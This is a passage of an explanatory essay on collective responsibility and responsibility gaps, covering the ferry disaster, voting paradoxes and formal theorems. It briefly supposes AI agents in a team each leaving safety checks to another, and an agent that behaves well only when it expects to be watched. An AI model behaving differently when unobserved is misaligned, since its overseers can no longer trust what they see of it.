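# Collective responsibility and responsibility gaps when firms or groups of AI agents cause harm

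## Harms that no one intended, and the terms needed to discuss them

Collective responsibility is the responsibility a group may bear for what it does, beyond that of its members. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly discussed it in relation to firms and states. The same questions now arise for groups of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, because a group of them can do serious harm that no person or single program intended. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when something that acts causes a harm for which no one is fully responsible, although a normal human who did the same would be. A much-discussed example is the loss of a British car ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, in 1987.

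### The ferry and the trial

On the night of 6 March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured in and the ship capsized within two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The assistant bosun, whose job it was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The captain had relied on the company's procedures for making sure the doors were closed, which his lawyer said had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. The British government's accident record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, lists 193 deaths, five more than investigators could confirm that year.

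*Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), the Law Commission's study of how English law should treat unintended killing, recounts the official inquiry's findings and what followed. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, looked beyond the sleeping man and held that everyone concerned in the management shared responsibility for its failure. He found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company, from top to bottom. No single person had charge of safety. An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then P & O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in October 1990 after the judge, Mr Justice Turner, directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. The prosecution then dropped its case against the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

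The company escaped conviction because of what lawyers call the identification doctrine. Under English law as it then stood, a company could commit manslaughter only through a person who counted as its embodiment, in practice a senior officer who was personally guilty of the crime. Turner also refused to let the prosecution combine the lesser faults of several people into one grave fault of the company. The case against the company therefore depended on the cases against the senior individuals, which failed for lack of evidence that each had disregarded a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonably prudent person in the same position. Ships' masters who worked for the company testified that the risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described their own precautions but did not say that P & O's system created an obvious danger.

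One commentator cited by the Law Commission argued that, under the identification doctrine, a company avoids liability more easily the more it spreads its powers among semi-autonomous managers. A company with nobody in charge of safety would therefore be harder to convict than one with a negligent safety director.

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" can mean several things in this story. The causes of the disaster included the assistant bosun's sleep and the fact that no one checked the doors after him. Causal responsibility carries no judgment, and it applies to the sea water as well. Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of moral blame. Answerability means being someone others can properly ask to explain and justify what happened. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or undergo punishment for it. It may exist without blame, as when a law makes the owner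 of a dangerous thing pay for the damage it does, however careful the owner was.

The acquittals of 1990 settled a question of criminal liability but left open whether anyone deserved blame, and Sheen had already said that many people did. Meeting one of these demands does not always meet the others. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical literature, reports that some writers think an apparent gap in blame can close once somebody explains why the harm happened. Da Silva doubts that this works in general, since a full explanation may still leave the victims with no one to blame and no redress. The bereaved could reasonably feel that the matter was not over even if a ferry company published every detail of its procedures.

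What does it take to be blameworthy? Christian List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, sets three conditions, which he treats as necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Moral agency.** The entity is an intentional agent that can also judge its choices as right or wrong and let those judgments guide it.
- **Relevant information.** It has the information needed to assess its choices in this way, or at least reasonable access to it.
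- **Free choice.** It has the freedom and control that the choice requires.

An intentional agent has states that represent how things are and states that set goals, and it can act on the two together. List allows that even a thermostat can be interpreted as an intentional agent, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off. Many animals are clearly intentional agents, but a moral agent must also be able to ask itself whether what it does is wrong. A fox cannot do this, so people do not hold it responsible for killing a hen.

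The other two conditions, control and information, are less simple than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard notion of control, on which a responsible agent must have been able to do otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt denied that responsibility requires this. The phrase "reasonable access" in the information condition matters for the ferry because the masters' testimony shows only that they had not thought of the danger, not that they could not have. Other lines took precautions that theirs did not, which suggests that the masters could have known.

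### Group agents, joint actions and unorganised collections

These conditions apply to one entity at a time, so when many parties contribute to a harm, it matters whether together they form a single entity. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) distinguishes cases that people ordinarily lump together as "groups".

A group agent is an organised collective that is an intentional agent in its own right. Firms, courts and states are the usual examples. List's test is whether observers need to ascribe beliefs and goals to the collective to explain what it does, as economists do when they model a firm as maximising profit. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly. Peter French, and later List with Philip Pettit, argued that some group agents are moral agents too. A set of AI agents might well count as a group agent if a fixed procedure merges their separate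 reports into one plan, which all of them then carry out, including those that had proposed something else. This would depend on how stable the set's goals are.

In a joint action, several agents cooperate but each still acts as a separate agent. List's examples are workers on strike and villagers who together provide a public good. Two coding agents that belong to different companies and split the work of repairing shared software would be doing something similar. However well they coordinate, there is no third agent that has the repair as its goal.

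An unorganised collection has no shared decision procedure. The pedestrians on a street form one, and so would the trading programs of rival banks if they all happened to sell on the same fall in price. List (in the earlier paper) imagines a freak stampede in a town centre. The flows of people meet in a way nobody could have foreseen and some are injured, though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. In List's view, there is no responsibility to assign here, just as there is none after a natural disaster, and "gap" may be the wrong word.

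In any kind of group, when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it may be hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. This is called the problem of many hands, and climate change is a standard example. It overlaps with responsibility gaps but, as Da Silva notes, is not the same thing, since a gap can arise even in a committee of three.

### A definition, and whether the ferry fits it

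The most exact definition of a responsibility gap comes from a paper on autonomous weapons. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, proposes that there is a gap exactly when:

1. a merely minimal agent does *x* (the Minimal Agency condition);
2. no one is responsible for *x* (the Responsibility Void condition);
3. a human person who had done *x* would be responsible for it (the Lack of Moral Agency condition).

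A merely minimal agent is an intentional agent that lacks moral agency. Himmelreich's example is a drone that bombs surrendering soldiers because it has misclassified them as legitimate targets. The Minimal Agency condition excludes floods and landslides, which are not anyone's actions. Some formal papers use "responsibility void" for the whole phenomenon, but here it names only one of the three conditions.

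For the ferry, let *x* be running a service with no reliable check that the bow doors were shut. The company did that, if companies can act at all, but it is disputed whether the company was a *merely minimal* agent. If firms can be moral agents, the Minimal Agency condition fails and there was no gap in Himmelreich's sense, because the company itself was to blame and the problem was that the legal system could not hold it responsible. List, applying the definition to this case, describes a merely minimal agent as one not "deemed a locus of responsibility", which is a weaker idea. On that reading, a court could close the gap by changing how it treats companies, whereas on Himmelreich's wording, no court could make the company a moral agent if it was not one already.

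Read literally, the Responsibility Void condition fails, because Sheen did find individuals at fault, and an acquittal for manslaughter does not make anyone morally innocent. List adds the word "fully", so that a gap requires only a shortfall in individual responsibility, not its complete absence. Da Silva similarly describes a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that anyone can bear under leading theories and the amount that strong intuitions support. These definitions keep the ferry as an example, but applying them requires judging how much responsibility the deaths of nearly two hundred people call for and how much the managers' separate shares add up to, and nobody has a way to measure either. Da Silva also reports the philosopher Lars Moen's doubt about whether the ferry is a good model case, since standard gap cases involve groups with a clear organisational structure.

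The remaining condition is Lack of Moral Agency. If one person had owned the ferry, commanded it, worked the doors and put to sea without checking them, most people would blame that person without hesitation. The trial evidence gives some reason for doubt, because if experienced masters did not see the risk, a lone owner might not have seen it either. The Law Commission thought such testimony would have caused difficulties for the prosecution even if the court had been willing to add up different people's faults. But the charge was reckless killing, and ordinary moral blame for carelessness requires much less, so by that standard the condition is met.

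So the ferry case is a responsibility gap only if the second condition reads "fully responsible" and the company was not itself a moral agent. Himmelreich concedes that the definition also, oddly, covers the actions of animals. A bear that kills a camper can satisfy all three conditions, yet few people think it is a moral problem that no one is responsible for the death. Himmelreich therefore hesitates to call gaps a problem in themselves. Anyone who thinks they are has to say what is lost when no one is responsible, whether that is compensation, deterrence, or something owed to the victims.

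It also leaves out some harms that one might expect it to cover. If the rival trading programs together bring down a market, the collection has not acted in the required sense, because it is not an agent. Each program has acted, but only by selling, and a human trader who sold on the same news would usually not be to blame. Great damage can therefore occur without a responsibility gap.

### Several AI agents, and two senses of alignment

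Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a responsibility gap because their makers cannot predict what they will do. He had single machines in mind. A multi-agent AI system, by contrast, consists of several AI agents that act in a shared setting. The agents may work as a team, as when one plans a piece of software, others write it and another tests it. Or they may be separate parties, like buying and selling agents that bargain for different customers. Computer scientists have studied such systems at length, but List observes that they have typically focused more on how the agents interact than on whether the system as a whole becomes an agent.

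A failure like the ferry's could also happen in a software team made up of AI agents. The agent that writes the code leaves the checking to the tester, the tester assumes that the planner has ruled out the dangerous cases, and the team releases software with a dangerous fault that no agent checked for, even though each did roughly what its instructions required.

Whether such a team would be misaligned depends on which of two kinds of alignment is meant. Loosely speaking, an AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend. Behavioural alignment is conduct that meets a stated standard, whatever produces it. Motivational alignment is having goals that match the intended ones, so it requires having goals. An agent that behaves well only because it expects somebody to be watching is behaviourally aligned for the time being, but not motivationally aligned. The ferry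 company was closer to the reverse. Its conduct was dangerous, although nobody there wanted the ship to sink and the company's goals, so far as it had any, were presumably those of any ferry operator.

The two senses of misalignment also apply to different things. A market or a loose group of programs can fall short of a standard of conduct, but only an intentional agent can have the wrong goals. Blame has a stricter requirement still, since it applies only to moral agents, while liability can fall on anyone the law picks out, including a company that merely deployed the system. An inspector might therefore find a team of AI agents misaligned as a whole but each agent in it aligned, and a court might then hold liable a firm that neither finding was about. This leaves open whether the entity judged aligned or misaligned must also be the one that bears responsibility. Alignment and responsibility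 may simply be judgments about different things, or a finding of misalignment may be of little use unless it applies to something that can also answer for the harm.

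## How a group can decide what none of its members would

On the Herald of Free Enterprise, nobody checked that the doors were shut. A group can also do harm when every member has checked carefully and reported honestly, because the rule that combines their reports may produce a decision each of them thinks is wrong.

### Three tests and three votes

Suppose a company's safety board has three members, Ines, Omar and Ruth, who must decide whether to ship a new electric scooter. Under the company's rules, the scooter ships only if it passes tests of its brakes, battery and frame, and the board settles each test by majority vote. Each member has a serious doubt about a different test.

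| | Brakes safe? | Battery safe? | Frame safe? | Should it ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | no | yes | yes | no |
| Omar | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ruth | yes | yes | no | no |
| Board | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, under the rule |

Every test passes by two votes to one, so the scooter ships. If the board had instead held a single vote on whether to ship, all three members would have voted no.

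Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) trace it to legal scholars who noticed it in courts with several judges. A court may have to rule against a defendant if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. On a court of three judges, a majority can accept each of these points even though only one judge accepts both. In List and Pettit's own example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safeguard against electrocution. All three oppose doing so, but a majority accepts each consideration in favour of it.

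Unanimous opposition of this kind is rare, but opposition by a majority is not. Each of the three members of the scooter board can vote on the three tests in eight ways, which makes 512 possible combinations of ballots. The scooter ships in 64 of them. In 42 of those 64, at least two members think it should not ship, including six in which all three think so. Real combinations would not all be equally likely, since the members look at the same evidence, but the conflict does not require an unusual pattern of votes.

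### The List and Pettit theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and a cleverer rule would do better. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a very broad kind can. Their theorem is about two or more people who judge connected statements, including at least "P", "Q", "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts every statement or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic, so that whoever accepts P and accepts Q also accepts "P and Q". No rule can always turn such judgments into a group view that is equally complete, consistent and closed if it also meets these conditions:

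- It works for every combination of judgments that rational people could hold (universal domain).
- It gives nobody's judgments special weight, so the result stays the same if two people swap their views (anonymity).
- It treats all statements alike. The group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and depends on it in the same way for every statement (systematicity).

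The three-person case shows why. Leaving the frame aside, two members of the same board accept "the brakes are safe", two accept "the battery is safe", and two accept "they are not both safe". A rule that counts people equally and treats statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If the board accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it also contradicts itself, because completeness then requires it to accept "both are safe" even though it has rejected "the brakes are safe".

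A group can therefore avoid this problem only by giving something up. It can let one person's judgments settle everything, which violates anonymity. It can hope that its members' views line up, so that a single order of the members puts the supporters of any statement all on one side. Majority voting then gives consistent results if the number of members is odd. The scooter board has no such order, because whoever is in the middle doubts a test that the people at both ends accept. Finally, a group can require a very large majority and leave some questions undecided. With four questions to settle, List's result requires more than three quarters of the votes, which means all three members of the board. The board would then neither pass nor fail any test, but it would agree not to ship.

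The scooter company's rule gives up systematicity instead. It puts the tests first and they determine the decision, so the members' views on shipping have no effect. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which statements should come first. A board that was sure the scooter should not ship could just as well infer that one of the parts must be unsafe, although these votes would not show which one.

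A group whose decision no member shares need not have a mind apart from its members. The nine votes on the tests completely determine what the board decides, and the decision cannot change unless somebody's vote does. But the decision does not depend on the members' opinions about shipping. Suppose all three had doubted the brakes and nothing else. Each would still think that the scooter should not ship, so their entries in the table's last column would not change, but the brakes would fail unanimously and the board would stop the scooter. The group's view on a question can thus depend entirely on its members' views without matching their views on that question.

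The same can happen gradually. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes may commit it to cuts that most of its members oppose, unless it reverses one of those votes.

### Whether any member is responsible

Suppose the scooter's brakes fail and riders are hurt. Pettit argued that no member is responsible for the decision in such a case, because every member opposed it. He called this the problem of no hands, in contrast to the problem of many hands. The philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009) replied in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that Pettit had drawn this conclusion too quickly.

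In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome under three conditions. The person must be a moral agent. Their conduct must be a cause of the outcome, meaning it was a necessary part of some set of actual choices that was enough to bring the outcome about. They must also have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. Ines meets all three conditions. Her vote for the battery helped it pass, and she could have voted against all three parts, which was the surest way to avoid helping the scooter to market. The same is true of Omar and Ruth, so there is no responsibility gap.

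Braham and van Hees disagree with Pettit about whether Ines's alternative was reasonable. She thought the battery was safe, so she would have had to misreport her opinion to vote against it. Pettit does not count that as an option she should have taken, whereas Braham and van Hees think strategic voting is often acceptable. Both views have some merit on a safety board. A vote that puts a product on the market is more than a report, but a false finding about the battery could mislead the engineers who read it. A general duty for members who oppose shipping to vote against all three parts would also, in effect, abolish the procedure the company chose. Each part would get exactly as many votes in favor as there are members who want to ship, so the result would be the same as in a single vote on shipping.

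Even if strategic voting is allowed, gaps can arise elsewhere. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Two places are equally likely, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither could have made a meeting more likely, so neither is responsible for the failure. A gap can also arise when everyone justifiably but falsely believes that what then happens is impossible. The ferry masters' ignorance of the danger would create such a gap only if it was justified, which is doubtful because other lines took precautions.

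Braham and van Hees also describe a less familiar problem, fragmentation, which occurs when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. They imagine a hiring committee that must choose between Ben and Alice, who both work on the theory of voting, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a voting theorist but not for it hiring a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for it hiring a man but not for it hiring a voting theorist.

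Their theorem is that a procedure free of both gaps and fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. It covers any way of combining people's separate choices, not only votes, but it requires at least three possible outcomes. If the only question is whether to ship, a plain majority vote has neither defect, as long as each voter thought that their vote might matter. The theorem also counts every way of grouping the outcomes, however trivial, as a feature that someone should be responsible for. It shows only that some possible course of events leads to a gap or fragmentation, and that course might be one that nobody expects.

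Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or dictators. They mention the Herald of Free Enterprise as a case in which a gap would let culpable managers escape responsibility. Fragmentation has drawbacks too. People can argue endlessly about whose features matter more, and voters can be responsible for what they most oppose. On this account, people in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader in 2000 were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, since a vote for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. Braham and van Hees set aside the possibility that the group itself is responsible where its members are not.

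Other rules leave gaps even if members may vote however they like. According to *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte worked out exactly which procedures like the scooter board's have no gaps. They do not hold a member responsible for a decision if no other ballot would have been better at avoiding it, considering all the ways the others might have voted. A gap is possible exactly when a ballot that is as good as any at avoiding a decision would lead to that decision if every member cast it. For the scooter, the best way to avoid shipping is to vote no on everything, and a group that did so would not ship, so there is no gap. More generally, there is no gap if each test always counts in the same direction.

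Suppose instead that the board has to judge whether a scooter is heavy and whether its brakes are strong, and that it ships the scooter if both answers are yes or both are no. (A heavy scooter with weak brakes does not stop in time, and a light one with strong brakes throws its rider.) All three members vote "heavy" and "strong", so the scooter ships. If Ines had voted "weak", she would have stopped the scooter if the others had agreed that it was heavy and split over the brakes. But if they had agreed that it was light and split over the brakes, the same vote would have caused it to ship. No ballot is better than hers in every case, so under the definition she is not responsible, and neither are the others. It is strange that a unanimous vote should leave nobody responsible, which is some reason to doubt the definition. The definition assumes that a member knows nothing about how her colleagues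 will vote, but board members usually know quite a lot.

### A stricter definition

Naumov and Tao use a more demanding definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. If the scooter board votes by simultaneous secret ballot, no member has such a strategy, because the other two might pass everything. So none of the three members is responsible under this definition, although the same ballots made all of them responsible under Braham and van Hees's.

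On this definition, a procedure for a yes-or-no decision has no gaps if and only if it is what Naumov and Tao call an elected dictatorship, in which, however things go, a single agent can at some point settle the matter either way. In their example, a dean who could decide a question alone passes it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. None of the committee members is responsible for the result, but the dean is, since the dean could have settled it either way.

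A procedure without a dictator can leave a responsibility gap for only one of its outcomes. To launch American Minuteman missiles, the president must give the order and two officers must turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. But nobody is responsible if they don't launch, even if the president has failed to respond to an attack, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. This asymmetry is desirable for many safety decisions. Suppose the scooter company gives a fourth person a veto after the ballots. She is not a dictator, because she cannot force the scooter onto the market. But if it ships, which is the outcome the company has most reason to fear, she is responsible because she could have stopped it.

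The theorem assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far. Suppose Bob has to draw one of two straws from Alice's hand. One would give him the result he wants, but he cannot know which, so it would be odd to blame him for drawing the other. Naumov and Tao therefore also require the agent to know the strategy. With this requirement, the procedures without gaps no longer match elected dictatorships exactly, but fall between a stricter and a looser version of the idea. The match also fails when there is a third option, because one agent may be able to block any given option without being able to force one.

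Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study the opposite problem, in which several agents are each responsible for the same outcome. If the US president vetoes a bill and Congress then fails to override the veto, either of them could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility, but psychologists use that phrase for group members checking or objecting less because others are present, so "overlapping responsibility" is a safer name. When agents act in turn and see all the earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship can avoid overlap, and if there are just two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The American procedure is an elected dictatorship, since Congress can pass or kill any bill by itself, but it still has overlap when a vetoed bill fails. A majority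 vote by secret ballot has no overlap and no dictator, but it leaves a responsibility gap.

Overlapping responsibility is less clearly a defect. Naumov and Tao worry that it leads to a "circle of blame" in which everyone blames someone else. That is a reason to expect careless behaviour, but it does not make anyone less blameworthy. If two people could each have stopped the scooter and neither did, the injured riders can blame both, which seems better than having no one to blame.

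### The order of decisions, and responsibility for a gap

Whether there is a responsibility gap can depend on the order in which members act. Suppose the scooter board votes aloud, first Ines, then Omar, then Ruth, and each votes as before. Ines still could not have guaranteed that the board would reject the scooter. Omar could have, by joining her in failing the brakes, and so could Ruth, by failing either the brakes or the battery. On the strict definition, Omar and Ruth are now responsible and Ines is not, although all three voted as they did in the secret ballot.

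In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order. In one of their examples, a dance team of a woman and two men is disqualified unless the woman and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If they all choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, which leaves a responsibility gap. If the woman chooses first, each man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, only she can guarantee a match, so only she is responsible if there is none.

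Changing who decides first does not always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can do nothing, but the board alone could not have saved the prisoner either, because the governor might have refused. So neither is responsible, and the same is true if the governor decides first.

For such cases, Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask who is responsible for the gap itself. Suppose that two factories on a river each hold enough waste to kill all the fish, and that factory A decides before factory B whether to dump it. If A dumps its waste, the fish die and nobody is responsible on the strict definition. B can no longer save them, and A could not have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped its own waste. But if A had held back, B alone would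 have decided whether the fish died, and would have been responsible if they did. A is therefore responsible for the fact that no one is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. With more factories, there can also be gaps at the second and higher orders. They prove that when *n* agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*, provided that the harm was avoidable.

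This works better for some cases than others. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair did not assign it. The chair is at fault for leaving no one responsible, and much the same could hold for whoever at the ferry company should have put someone in charge of safety. But factory A poured poison into a river and killed the fish, and most people would hold it directly responsible for that. A has to be held responsible indirectly, for the fact that no one was responsible, only because it is not responsible under the first-order definition, given something B might have done but did not.

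Jiang and Naumov show that testing a procedure for gaps before it is used can be very hard when the procedure is given as a logical formula. Checking that it has no overlap is Π₂-complete, and checking that it has no gap is Π₃-complete. The subscript is the number of alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is" in the question. To rule out a gap, one must show that for every harmful course of events there is an agent with an action such that, for every later action by the others, the harm does not occur. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any question of that form, and computer scientists do not expect to find an efficient method for such questions. Checking that somebody is responsible at some order up to *d* whenever the harm occurs is Π₂*d*₊₁-complete, so each further order puts the problem in a harder class. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither first-order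 gaps nor overlap is only Π₂-complete.

A computer can check all 512 combinations of ballots on the scooter board almost instantly. Twenty agents who each cast three yes-or-no votes can produce more than a billion billion combinations. These results describe the worst case, however, and some procedures are easy to check. Any procedure that ends with one agent freely choosing yes or no has no gap under the strict definition.

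### What the definitions leave out

Whether anyone is responsible depends heavily on what it means to say that someone could have done otherwise. Naumov, Tao and Jiang take this requirement from Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in 1969 to argue against it. They interpret it to mean that the person could have guaranteed a different result, which is more than people ordinarily require. If the board and the governor both refuse clemency to an innocent prisoner, each has made the execution certain, but neither is responsible under this definition because the other had the power to refuse. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that both would be responsible if agents were responsible for what their actions make certain. Since the gap closes under this other reasonable definition, it is weak evidence that nobody is to blame.

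The strict definition also doesn't depend on what kind of agent has the power to prevent the outcome. If a company gives the final say to a program, there is no gap in Naumov and Tao's sense, even if the program cannot tell right from wrong. There may still be a gap in Himmelreich's sense, since the program would be a merely minimal agent. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers, but their theorems don't determine how.

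Finally, the models assume a fixed procedure and end when it produces a decision. Ines could have objected to the rule when the company adopted it. She could have asked for a vote on shipping once she saw the three results, or told the directors that the whole board was against it. None of this was certain to work, but people do blame those who foresee a harm and do not try to prevent it. If she foresaw that three split votes would put a scooter on the market that nobody on the board trusted, and said nothing, she may be to blame for accepting the result even if voting differently could not have changed it.

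She might answer that she deferred to her colleagues. Two of the three thought the brakes were safe, so she may have been wrong. This is a fair defence of accepting any single test result, but a poor defence of the decision to ship. Suppose that each member judges a part correctly 80 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that each part has a 50 per cent chance of being safe before anyone tests it. A part that passes by two votes to one then has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the chance that all three parts are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If each part had a 90 per cent chance of being safe before testing, the chance that all three are safe would be about 92 per cent, leaving an 8 per cent chance that the scooter is dangerous. Ines could therefore accept her colleagues' judgment on every test and still have good reason to object to shipping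 the scooter.

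## Whether a firm itself can be to blame

Ines, Omar and Ruth may each deserve some blame for the scooter, but customers, newspapers and courts would say that the company, rather than any of them, put it on the market. If that is literally true and the company is a moral agent, the injured riders can blame the company, whatever the three board members can say in their own defence. Defenders of the view that a firm itself can be to blame have to show that firms really act and that they have the capacities blame requires.

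### Which acts belong to the firm

Much of the modern debate goes back to Peter French's article *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). French distinguished two senses of responsibility. The first, which the lecture notes *Corporate Moral Agency* call the "who-dun-it" sense, only attributes an event to somebody. The second is accountability, which presupposes a relationship in which one party has to answer to another, such as a promise, a contract or a hiring. Firms enter into such relationships every day, and French concluded that they are "full-fledged moral persons", with the rights and duties that moral persons normally have.

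For French, a firm's corporate internal decision structure makes an act the firm's own. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which position and who reports to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the firm's. Some of these rules are procedural and others are part of the firm's policy. At the scooter company, the chart gives the safety board its authority, and the rule about the three tests turns nine votes into a company decision. If a warehouse manager had sent the scooters out before the board met, that would have been the manager's act, not the company's. When the board does decide, the same event can truly be described both as three people voting, each for their own reasons, and as the company deciding to sell a scooter for reasons found in its policy.

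This works better for decisions than for omissions. The ferry company never decided, through any recognised procedure, to run ships without a reliable check on the doors, because nobody was required to make a decision about the matter. French's structure also leaves open whether the firm is fit for blame, since a company could have an organisation chart, rules and policies that never require anyone to ask whether its actions are wrong. Later defenders of corporate responsibility mostly claim less than French did about persons and rights. List, for instance, gives a qualified "no" when considering whether responsible groups must also have rights of their own.

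### Whether the agency is real

Many people would accept French's second description as a manner of speaking. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that to ascribe a belief or an attitude to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List allows that this may be right about the working class, which is too amorphous to act as one, but not about firms and states. His argument has two premises:

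1. Social scientists cannot explain what certain organised groups do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them.
2. If scientists cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, that is a good reason to believe, at least provisionally, that it has the property.

So there is good reason to believe these groups are intentional agents. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on similar grounds. List's examples include models of the Cold War in which the United States and the Soviet Union are players, each with objectives and with beliefs about what the other will do. He admits that such explanations are somewhat simplistic.

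The first premise is the most doubtful, because "cannot explain" is a strong claim. Anyone who knew the rule and how Ines, Omar and Ruth had voted on each part could predict, without ascribing any belief to the company, that the scooter would ship. But rivals, customers and regulators rarely know this much about a firm. And the company's view that the scooter is fit to sell can't be shorthand for the board members' opinions, as Quinton's theory would have it, since all three think it isn't. The argument probably shows only that in practice we can't do without talk of a firm's beliefs, but that may be enough. Nobody can explain a person's actions by listing the states of their brain cells either, and few conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

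How much the argument proves also depends on what an agent is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an intentional agent if treating it as one is a good way to predict it. List requires that it actually have representations, goals and the capacity to act on them, and he treats successful prediction only as evidence that it does. A shell company that exists only to carry out its owner's instructions is very predictable if we assume it wants to avoid tax, but an explanation that mentioned only the owner would be just as good.

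### The three conditions, applied to a firm

Blame requires more than intentional agency. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit said that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which on the evidence available to it, and has the control to act on that judgment. He and List kept these conditions in *Group Agency* (2011). List's later version, given at the start, moves the capacity for moral judgment into the first condition, so the second covers only information. This is an improvement, because any firm that makes a dangerous product faces a choice between better and worse options, and the difficult question is whether it can judge them.

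Suppose the scooter company has a board of directors, a compliance office, and reporting lines through which shops and mechanics pass on complaints. A regulator writes that it would be wrong to sell a scooter whose brakes one of the company's own experts distrusts. The compliance office can dispute this, or agree and have the sale stopped. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit calls an agent of this kind conversable, meaning that others can challenge it with reasons and expect reasons back, which nobody can do with an animal. Pettit argues that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions, and that corporations are too because they are conversable.

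List notes that many organisations have compliance departments and ethics committees. Their existence proves little by itself. If a compliance department can only file complaints, or if the directors overrule it whenever a sale is at stake, the company can make moral judgments but does not act on them, so it fails the first condition. One might also object that the company responds to reasons only because some of its members do. List replies that it does not matter how the capacity arises, as long as the company itself has it. This reply is convincing if the compliance department's findings bind everybody, whoever works there, but less so if everything depends on one conscientious employee who could resign.

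List considers the information condition relatively unproblematic, since a corporation can find out what its products do at least as well as any individual can. But information in a firm is scattered. Ten shops might each report one frayed brake cable, which would not alarm any one shop. Whether the company knows that it has a faulty cable depends on whether the ten reports reach the same desk. If they don't, the company still has reasonable access to the information, because it only has to read reports it has already received. Ignorance excuses an agent that is not at fault for it, but a firm that has set up its reporting lines badly is at fault. Sheen's inquiry into the ferry disaster found that in 1985 one of the company's masters had asked for a panel on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and that managers ashore had ridiculed the idea. The company could therefore have known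 of the danger, even if the masters who testified at the trial had never thought of it.

List finds control the trickiest condition. He takes it to require at least that the firm could have done something else, and that its own beliefs and goals made the difference to what it did. The first requirement is often easy to establish, for example when the directors considered a safer course and rejected it. The second is harder, because everything a firm does involves some person doing something, so the firm's decision may seem to have no effect of its own.

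In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit answer with the example of a closed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule strikes the glass at the weak spot, but because the water was boiling, it was almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, the scooter company's decision to ship ensures that somebody will drive the scooters to the shops, since a dispatcher will replace any driver who falls ill. List has since put the point in terms of difference-making. The scooters would still have reached the shops if this driver had refused, but not if the company had decided against shipping. The answer is weaker for a firm in which one person does everything that matters, since nobody would step in if that person refused.

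A firm with working procedures of this kind meets all three conditions about as well as many people do. The ferry company is a harder case. Nobody was in charge of safety, so it is unclear how a judgment that its practice was wrong could have changed what its ships did. People most want to blame the company for leaving nobody in charge, but that same fault is a reason to doubt that it was fit for blame.

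### Why a gap does not show who fills it

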